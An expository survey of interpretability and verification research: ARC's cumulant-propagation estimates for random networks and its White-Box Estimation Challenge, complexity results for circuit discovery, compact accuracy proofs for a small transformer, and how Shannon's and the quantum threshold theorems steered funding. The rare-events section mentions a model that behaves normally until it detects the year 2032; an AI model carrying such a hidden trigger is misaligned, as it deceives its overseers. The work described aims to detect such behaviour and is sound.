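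Suppose n is 1,000 and we want a squared error slightly below 1/n³, or one in a billion. Order 3 isn't quite accurate enough, so we use order 4, which takes about n⁴ = 10¹² steps. Sampling needs a billion runs of a million steps each, or 10¹⁵ steps in total. These figures ignore constant factors, which depend on K and on the depth.

Both theorems are average-case guarantees over random weights. The estimate for a particular network could be far off, and there would be no way to tell from the calculation.

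The theorems don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues used it in most of their experiments. They believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work.

### Experiments with random networks

The experiments used networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion (2³⁴) samples. They measured computation in arithmetic operations.

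With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes using less than a hundredth as many operations for the same error. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With 8 it was smaller, and at K = 4 the method did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

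ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that although its algorithms need fewer operations than sampling, they often take longer on a real computer because no one has seriously optimised the code.

Because the estimates are differentiable, gradient descent can also train a network on them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the smaller network stops being random as soon as training begins.

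### Estimating rare events

ARC is most interested in events that are too rare for sampling to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested several estimation methods on transformers with one to four layers.

In random networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the last of the four activation functions with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as many operations as sampling with 5,695 inputs.

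For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling gives a larger typical error than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, about two in a million. It remained better than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

This is a large improvement, but the event is simple. A single neuron in an untrained network exceeds a fixed number on inputs from a known distribution. The catastrophe detector in ARC's example would itself be a large trained system.

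### Depth and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

The theorems assume a fixed depth as the width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If so, the method should lose accuracy when the number of layers is a sizeable fraction of the width. It is an open problem whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, even for random networks. The same question is open for narrow networks as the tolerance goes to zero.

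In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the network's mean outputs within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The program may use sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

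| Round | Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

In both main phases the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The new ratio of depth to width is 1/64, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments with 4 layers and width 256.

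Several of the strong Phase 1 entries ran the network on a fixed, very evenly spread set of inputs instead of random ones. One of these, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling. The score combines the squared error with the share of the budget used.

Another participant used a language model to help survey the published methods (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*). At 32 layers, the best estimator based on cumulants had 77 per cent less error than the K = 3 method, but still about eight times the error of using an evenly spread set of inputs. The survey found no published technique that could account for the low errors of two entries at the top of the leaderboard. Those entries disappeared in the final public rescoring, and the entry that then took first place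 had no published explanation either.

jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which ordinary sampling overtakes a simple weight-based estimator for the same number of operations. At width 64 this happened before 24 layers, and at width 1,024 it took at least 48. At Phase 1's width and depth, the two were roughly level. These results agree with the theorems, which promise an advantage only for networks that are wide enough for their depth. They count against ARC's expectation about the best algorithms, but only weakly, because better mechanistic methods may still turn up.

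The Phase 2 entry *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines the two approaches in a weighted average, giving three-quarters of the weight to an estimate from propagated covariances and one quarter to sampling.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the organisers would announce the winners on 15 November, but neither phase's final results appeared to be public in early December 2026.

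### Trained networks

Training is a bigger obstacle than depth. Cumulant propagation starts from normal distributions and keeps the lowest-order departures from them. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants may matter much more, and the method would drop them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step is to update an explanation after each step of training, and the explanation would identify which higher-order cumulants the estimator should keep.

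ARC has worked on one small example, a network with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. It approximates the network by a polynomial and uses the coefficients as the explanation. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. The network's mean output is then an infinite sum that depends on the coefficients. When ARC described the work in 2025, it could compute this sum efficiently only in some cases. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC said it had no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understood, and called continued failure to find one a potential "huge red flag".

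Cryptography gives one reason to doubt that anyone can recover the structure from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal no more than running the network. ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This might work for a developer who controls the training, but not for someone who receives only the finished weights.

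With real data, some facts about the world have to come from samples, because how often users will ask for homework help, for example, cannot be calculated from a model's weights. ARC considers this safe because nothing has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training might produce a model that does. It would use samples to learn the distribution of inputs, then analyse the model mechanistically. ARC says it has spent very little time on the details.

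Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it might take far more computation than training the network did. In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour they explain. The main evidence that it is not much harder is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand too. It is a large extrapolation from this record to hope that gradient descent, which finds more complex behaviour than people can, could also find the explanations. The director puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent, and sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out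 within six to twelve months.

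## Is interpreting a network tractable, and does it make proofs shorter?

ARC's plan depends on explanations that can be found with reasonable effort. Researchers can use complexity theory to study how hard explanations are to find once they define "explanation" precisely. Under most definitions they have tried, finding the smallest explanation of a ReLU network is NP-hard or worse, though weaker explanations are often easy to find. Understanding a small transformer cut the computation needed to prove a bound on its accuracy by a factor of about four million, but the bound was lower than the true accuracy.

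### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. The models take binary features and output yes or no. One question is how few features must change to flip the output. Another is which sufficient reason is smallest, where a sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take.

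Both are easy for a linear model. Suppose the model answers "yes" when

4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 5

and all three features are 1, so the total is 9. To flip the answer, change the features with the largest weights first. Changing x₁ leaves a total of 5, which is still a "yes", and changing x₂ as well leaves 2, so the smallest change is two features. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. With x₁ and x₂ fixed at 1 the total is at least 7, and no single feature is enough.

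With a hidden layer, ranking the features no longer works. Barceló and colleagues prove this by translating a graph problem into a network, and a simplified version needs only one hidden layer. Imagine a museum where every corridor must have a guard on at least one end. The network has one input per junction, equal to 1 if a guard stands there. For each corridor between junctions u and v it has a neuron

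ReLU(1 − xᵤ − xᵥ)

which outputs 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" if these outputs add up to zero. With no guards the answer is "no", and the smallest change that flips it is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. Five corridors in a ring need three guards. Finding the smallest number for an arbitrary museum is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

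The table gives their results. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees, never test the same feature twice on one path. The last row concerns counting. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true.

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
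| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Questions about ReLU networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about decision trees or linear models, which agrees with the usual view that ReLU networks are harder to interpret. But even for decision trees, a standard example of an interpretable model, finding the smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete. That problem is easier for linear models than for decision trees, but counting is harder. An efficient algorithm can approximate the count for linear models, but probably not for ReLU networks.

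Depth also matters, at least for finding the smallest change. Under a standard kind of assumption in parameterized complexity, this problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the weights have few digits. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which most authors define by what people can understand, and they note that their analysis covers only the worst case.

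### Finding circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network for a circuit, a subset of neurons that produces some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned the main things researchers want from circuits into formal problems. The simplest is to find at most u neurons that give the network's output on one given input when we delete all the others.

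Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, so the hard part is finding one. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of size 10. The search problem is NP-complete, and it is W[1]-hard even if we treat the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weight sizes and the circuit size all as parameters. So unless FPT = W[1], looking only for small circuits in shallow networks does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

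| Query | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that carry the output over when "patched" into runs on other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
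| A working circuit with at least one indispensable neuron | polynomial time | open |

Under standard assumptions, the first three queries also cannot be approximated efficiently in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered, which include algorithms that may fail on a small number of inputs and algorithms that are right only with high probability. For one input, however, the fourth query is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, because trying every subset of H takes at most 2^|H| runs, or 4,096 for 12 neurons. Finding neurons that fire on every input in one list and on none in another is also easy, because we only have to run the network on both lists.

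The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which binary search can find. The search puts the neurons in any order and deletes them from the front. The output is right with none deleted and wrong with all deleted, so at some point deleting one more neuron changes it from right to wrong. The search first deletes half the neurons. If the output is still right, there is such a point later in the order, and otherwise there is one earlier. Repeated halving finds one among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs. The circuit just before that point gives the right output and contains one neuron it cannot do without, but any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

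Adolfi and colleagues use this to interpret the mixed record of circuit discovery. A well-known automated method by Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that the jump from NP to Σ₂ᵖ in the first row partly explains "interpretability illusions", circuits that match the network on the test examples but fail elsewhere.

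### Explanations for a whole dataset

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found a setting in which explaining a model's behaviour in general is easier than explaining one decision. They allow a sufficient reason, which is a set of features, to hold only with some probability, such as 95 per cent, when the remaining features are random. A local reason applies to one input, while a global reason is a single set of features for all inputs, with the probability averaged over them.

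Fixing more features can make a local explanation worse. Take the model "x₁ or x₂" with random bits, and the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, for which the model outputs "yes". If we fix nothing, three-quarters of random inputs give "yes". If we fix x₁ = 0, only half do. A search that drops features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller explanation.

This cannot happen to the global average. Let p be the probability of "yes" once we know the chosen features. Two random inputs that agree on those features get the same answer with probability

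p² + (1 − p)²

This function is convex, so splitting the inputs into finer groups can raise its average but never lower it. In the example, the average is 0.625 with nothing fixed and 0.75 with x₁ fixed. One can therefore find a set that contains no smaller explanation by dropping features one at a time until any further removal would take the average below the target.

If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The local version is NP-hard for neural networks even with a fixed dataset. The smallest global set is harder to find. If the features are independent, a greedy method can approximate the smallest global contrastive reason (a set of features whose change tends to alter the answer). The approximation factor grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset. For a single input, no bounded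 approximation is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The basic result depends heavily on the dataset, though. In a set of 1,000 photographs, a handful of pixels may be enough to distinguish all the pictures. Once those pixels are fixed, only one picture in the dataset matches, so every matching picture trivially gets the same answer. Taken literally, the definition then makes those pixels a sufficient reason for any model's decisions, which reveals nothing about how the model works.

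### Circuits that come with proofs

A circuit that matches the network on sampled inputs may stop matching after a tiny change to one of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) use the verifier α,β-CROWN to rule this out. They join the network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ for every input in a small region. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

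The tests used image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains camera images for steering an aircraft on the ground. "Robust" gives the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole region, which is 100% for the certified circuits.

| Dataset | Sampling: time | Size | Robust | Certified: time | Size |
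|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Most circuits found by sampling were unreliable, and a reliable circuit needed only one to three more components on average. The certified search took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling.

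A second guarantee covers the neurons outside the circuit, which researchers often set to zero or to their average values. Both choices are somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues certify that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every combination of values those neurons can take across a region of inputs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 90 minutes per circuit, and fewer than half of the circuits found by setting neurons to zero or to their averages passed the same test.

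Hadad and colleagues also study what "minimal" should mean. Suppose three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it intact, so a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck. They prove that the search cannot get stuck if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and that certifying both guarantees together ensures this under some conditions on the regions.

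Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components might exist. To limit how much smaller it could be, they collect small groups of components whose removal breaks the guarantee. Every valid circuit must include at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit they found was exactly that size, which proved that no smaller one existed. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, but a standard solver was able to do it for these networks.

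For language models, proofs so far cover much smaller pieces. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* re-examines two attention heads (components that determine which tokens to draw information from) in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier researchers had labelled them "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the method tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when the numbers representing the words change slightly. For the smallest changes tested, it succeeded on every prompt for one head but on only one prompt for the other. Two heads outside the published pair passed together on all 60 prompts.

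A failed proof does not show that a head is unstable, since the bounds may be loose. The changes are also far smaller than replacing a word. By the paper's calibration, even changes two to four times as large are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates one error term by sampling and adds a safety factor, so those certificates are weaker than strict proofs.

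### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The work described so far uses verifiers to check explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation to shorten a proof. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The theorem to prove for each network is a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs.

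There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and it becomes infeasible for longer sequences because each extra number multiplies the count of inputs by 64.

Inspecting the weights showed how the networks work. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that bypasses the head.

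Even a modest part of this understanding makes the proof much shorter. The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so its behaviour on a mixed sequence lies between its behaviours on simpler ones. The network is right on (5, 17, 41, 30) if it is right on all the related sequences that contain the maximum, 41, the last number, 30, and at most one other value, such as (5, 5, 41, 30) and (17, 17, 41, 30). The proof therefore has to check only about 64³ combinations of three values, with a few arrangements of each.

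An even shorter proof has to avoid listing the triples. It can group all the numbers well below the maximum, which get little attention, and assume that the worst of them is present. It can also bound the head and the direct path separately and add the bounds. Each step discards some information about which values occur together, and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever it discards.

A trick that Gross and colleagues call "mean+diff" recovers part of the tightness lost by bounding terms separately. Suppose we want to minimise f(y) + g(y, z), where y is 0 or 1, z is 1 or −1, f(y) = 10y, and g(y, z) = −10y + z. The true minimum is −1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −11, and their sum, −11, is too low because the two minima use different values of y. If we first move the average of g over z, which is −10y, into f, the two parts become 0 and z, and the bound equals the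 true minimum of −1.

They wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy runs a computation on the weights, which determines the bound and the running time, and a short general argument shows that the bound is valid for any network of this kind. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of free parameters that the explanation doesn't specify and that must be read from the network.

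| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three values | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Avoid listing triples | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also use the cheapest bound on attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The step from the first row to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The step to the third row cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Understanding the network shortened these proofs, but most of the reduction came from knowing how its parts fit together. The more detailed account of what the head had learned reduced the work much less. At this size, the proof in the last row takes no fewer operations than the one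 in the third. It would take fewer only with a larger vocabulary or a wider network.

The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Some strategies treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. On networks where this was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds, though the correlation was moderate.

This suggests using proofs to judge explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave incompatible accounts of how they worked, both apparently valid. Turning each account into a proof makes them comparable, because the better one should give a tighter bound for the same proof length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. If the proof leaves nothing to the reader's judgement, a plausible account that does not match the weights should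 fail this test.

### How small errors grow

In Gross and colleagues' networks, the matrix that determines attention is the product of four smaller matrices. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the matrix with that component alone changes little.

But working this out directly requires multiplying the matrices, one of the computations a shorter proof is meant to avoid. We can instead simplify each factor first. The error in each factor is also small, but if we don't know how the errors combine, the error bound must allow for them reinforcing one another as much as possible. That makes the bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial.

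The same thing happens whenever many small errors have no known pattern. If 10,000 independent errors are each 0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically around 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors mostly cancel. They suggest assuming the typical case instead of the worst case, as ARC, which funded their work, has done with heuristic estimates.

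Extra layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in every layer with one shared list of features. If εₗ is a bound on the error of this description at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and δₗ is the new error made at that layer. With a constant of 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error at the first.

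Automation would remove a serious bottleneck, since people had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each model and task. So far, the method gives useful bounds only for individual layers. Its bounds for a whole model are vacuous, even for a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters. Part of δₗ comes from several features acting on the same neuron, and penalising such overlaps when training the crosscoder reduces this part. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10 per cent without it. The description still gets worse with depth, and by one measure its quality fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

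### Does hardness mean that interpretability cannot work?

The hardness theorems do not justify that conclusion, because they concern algorithms that find the smallest explanation, or one close to it, for every network. A researcher may be satisfied with a circuit twice as large as necessary on one particular network, and Hadad and colleagues sometimes found circuits that were provably the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues themselves point out that an NP-complete query can be given to a SAT solver, a program for satisfiability problems that often works well in practice.

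*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives an argument that does not depend on computing time. It measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must give a different output on some input. The proof is nearly immediate, since a simpler explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be a shorter program for the same function.

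The four-number transformer shows how little this may matter. "Output the largest number" is a very short program, and its output differs from the average network's on only 0.08 per cent of inputs, or about 13,000 out of 16.8 million. That makes it an excellent explanation of what the network does, though for someone worried about rare failures, the 13,000 exceptions may be what matters. Rao's theorem guarantees that some exceptions exist but does not determine how many there are or whether they are dangerous.

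I think the theorems are most useful for checking what a particular method could have found. If a fast method finds a circuit, it probably doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or that it matches the network on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have some structure that makes the hard problems easy, but they think the evidence so far counts against it.

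The small successes support only a limited conclusion. Gross and colleagues chose a task with an obvious algorithm and a one-layer network, and left out the ReLU layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer. They could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

Moving to a larger model has also meant changing the model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) concluded that at the scale of GPT-2 "we must build the object we can verify". He had used automated solvers to verify small transformers' circuits for choosing the right closing quotation mark or bracket, but the same approach failed on a model of GPT-2's size. He then removed one of the model's standard operations, which slightly reduced performance, and replaced the attention heads he kept with short programs. The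 circuit he constructed for quotation marks needed only three connections and passed verification. For brackets, a closely related task, extraction was exact only when he kept all 144 heads.

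## Where has a feasibility theorem steered research and funding in engineering?

A proof that something is possible can attract researchers and money long before anyone has a practical way to do it. If this happened for neural network verification, theorems about small or random networks could matter more than their direct uses suggest. Four theorems from communications, quantum computing, cryptography and medical imaging had some effect of this kind. Documents from NASA or US funding programmes refer to the first three. The link to funding is weaker for the fourth, on compressed sensing, but one of its discoverers helped bring the technique into MRI scanners. Practical use began within about 20 years in every case except quantum computing, where nobody has yet built a large fault-tolerant machine.

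### Shannon's limit on communication

Before 1948, according to the University of Waterloo, people commonly believed that the only way to make errors arbitrarily rare on a noisy channel was to slow transmission towards zero. Repeating each bit involves this trade-off. If a channel flips one bit in ten, sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent and the speed to a third. With five copies, the error rate is 0.9 per cent and the speed is a fifth.

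Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that the speed need not keep falling. Every channel has a capacity C. At any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as we like, and at any rate above C, no code does. A code here is a rule for adding redundancy to a message. For a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and Gaussian noise of power N, the capacity in bits per second is

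C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for the channel that flips one bit in ten. If we send 1,000 bits, about 100 of them flip, in one of roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ likely patterns. The receiver could see any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so there is room for about 2⁵³¹ messages whose noisy versions hardly overlap. The channel can therefore carry about 531 bits of message for every 1,000 bits sent. Shannon showed that transmitted sequences picked at random almost always come close to this ideal packing.

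In *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, a memorial article by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, Robert Gallager explains that the real problem after Shannon proved good codes exist was finding a decoder that someone could build. Popular accounts, such as the one in MIT News, often stress instead that Shannon didn't show how to find good codes. Science News repeats a joke among coding theorists that almost all codes are good except the ones they know about. Picking a good code at random is easy, but a receiver that compared its input with all 2⁵³¹ possible messages would never finish.

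Deep-space communication was the first field to benefit. For signal power S and noise power N₀ per hertz, widening the bandwidth raises the capacity towards 1.44 S/N₀ bits per second, so each bit needs at least 0.69 N₀ of energy. Costello and Forney (2006) calculate in *Channel Coding* that an uncoded signal with one error per 100,000 bits needs 9.1 N₀ per bit, about 13 times the minimum. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is about a factor of two. Coding could thus save up to 11.2 dB of transmitter power.

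At energies close to the Shannon limit, a receiver gets more than one bit in ten of an uncoded signal wrong, so an efficient system had to use a code. Massey (1992), in *Deep-Space Communications and Coding*, writes that in the early 1960s this reasoning "impelled NASA" to plan for coding on the Mariner spacecraft due for launch in 1969. A saving of 1 dB was worth about $1 million in the mid-1960s, and the Mariner code saved 2.2 dB. Pioneer 9 launched with a different code in 1968.

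A later NASA programme used Shannon's limit to set its target. *Recent Advances in Coding Theory for Near Error-Free Communications*, by Cheung, Deutsch and colleagues, describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compared the code used on Voyager with the limit and found that a further gain of 4 dB was possible. This finding motivated NASA's Deep Space Network to begin a long-term research effort in 1982. It aimed for half of that gain, 2 dB, because decoders would become far more complex closer to the limit. In 1986 a computer search found a code that gained 2.11 dB.

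The code was intended for missions in the far future, but the Challenger disaster delayed the launch of the Galileo probe to Jupiter, which gave engineers time to add a modified version. Its decoder was about 256 times as complex as Voyager's. Rice (1984), in *Mission Science Value/Cost Savings From the Advanced Imaging Communication System (AICS)*, had estimated that earlier improvements in coding and image compression were together worth $3 million for Voyager and $4.5 million for Galileo, based on what the same gains would have cost by other means, such as a more powerful transmitter.

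Getting close to the limit took 45 years. By 1971 some coding theorists had lost confidence, and a workshop in Florida became known as "coding is dead". Gallager had invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes by the early 1960s, in which each check involves only a few bits, so a decoder can refine its guesses step by step. The hardware of the time was too slow for these codes, and most researchers forgot them for 30 years.

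In 1993 Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. These codes use two simple encoders, one of which receives the message in scrambled order. Two decoders then repeatedly exchange estimates of how likely each bit is to be a 1. At one error per 100,000 bits, turbo codes came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit, and many people assumed the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake. Turbo codes entered the deep-space standards in 1999, according to NASA Tech Briefs' *Software for Turbo Decoding on Digital Signal Processors* (2002). Other researchers rediscovered LDPC codes, and one design came within 0.04 dB of the limit in simulation.

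The evidence that the theorem steered NASA is good, because Cheung and colleagues worked at the laboratory and wrote while the new decoder was still being built. Massey's account is less direct, because he wrote it about 30 years after the decision he describes.

Other causes also mattered for coding as a whole. Hamming and Golay began the theory of error-correcting codes largely independently of Shannon, as Golomb notes in the memorial article. Much of the later research tried to maximise the number of errors a code was guaranteed to correct, and Costello and Forney explain that this was not the way to reach capacity. Berrou's work on turbo codes began with an attempt to put an existing decoder on a chip. Hardware also became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006. Engineers could use Shannon's formula to calculate how much they could still gain, but for most of that time it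 gave them little help in choosing a method.

### The quantum threshold theorem

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that one could factor large numbers efficiently, which would break widely used encryption. But qubits are easily disturbed, and many physicists expected noise to ruin any long computation. Between 1995 and 1997 several groups showed how to correct the errors, even when the correcting operations also introduce errors.

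The threshold theorem gives the condition for this to work. Suppose a code protects one logical qubit by spreading it over several physical ones, and can correct any single error. Two errors are then needed to cause a failure. If each physical operation fails with probability p, the encoded operation fails with probability of about cp², where c is the number of harmful pairs of errors. Encoding therefore helps if p is below 1/c, which is the threshold p*. Encoding the encoded qubits again squares the benefit, and after L levels the failure rate is

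p_L = p* (p/p*)^(2^L)

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 per cent. The table shows what happens to a machine just above it and to one well below it.

| Levels of encoding | Failure rate if p = 2% | Failure rate if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 1 in a million |
| 3 | useless | 1 in 10 billion |

If each level replaces each qubit with seven, three levels require at least 343 physical qubits per logical qubit. The theorem also assumes that errors in different places are nearly independent, that the error rate does not rise as the machine grows, and that the machine can correct many blocks at once.

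Engineers soon began to use the result. *A Practical Architecture for Reliable Quantum Computers* (Oskin, 2002) presents a design for large machines based on the theorem, at a time when working devices had only five to seven qubits. In the same year, a panel of researchers wrote a plan for the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence agencies.

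The second version, ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), states the theorem in words: below a threshold error rate, error correction would let a quantum computer run indefinitely. The experiments of the time were far from that precision, and the panel wrote that the roadmap's overall purpose was "to help achieve these thresholds". It set two goals:

- By 2007, encode a logical qubit in several physical qubits, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state to another set of qubits. This would take about ten physical qubits.
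- By 2012, implement a concatenated code, meaning one with several levels of encoding as in the theorem. This would take about 50.

The panel also graded each kind of hardware on a list of milestones, including logic operations precise enough for fault tolerance. The roadmap influenced which projects could get funding. In one call for proposals, the Army Research Office and ARDA asked every applicant to explain how the work would "conform to or extend beyond" the roadmap.

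The experiments took much longer than the panel had hoped. The clearest demonstration of the theorem's central prediction came in 2024, when Google tested its Willow chip with the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and improves protection by enlarging the grid instead of adding levels. Each increase in the grid's side, from 3 to 5 qubits and then from 5 to 7, cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest version used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle of correction. It preserved information more than twice as long as the chip's best single qubit.

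Based on Google's figures, reaching an error rate of one in a million per cycle would take ten more steps, each dividing the error rate by 2.14, for a total reduction of about 2,000-fold. The grid would then be 27 qubits wide, and each logical qubit would need 1,457 physical ones.

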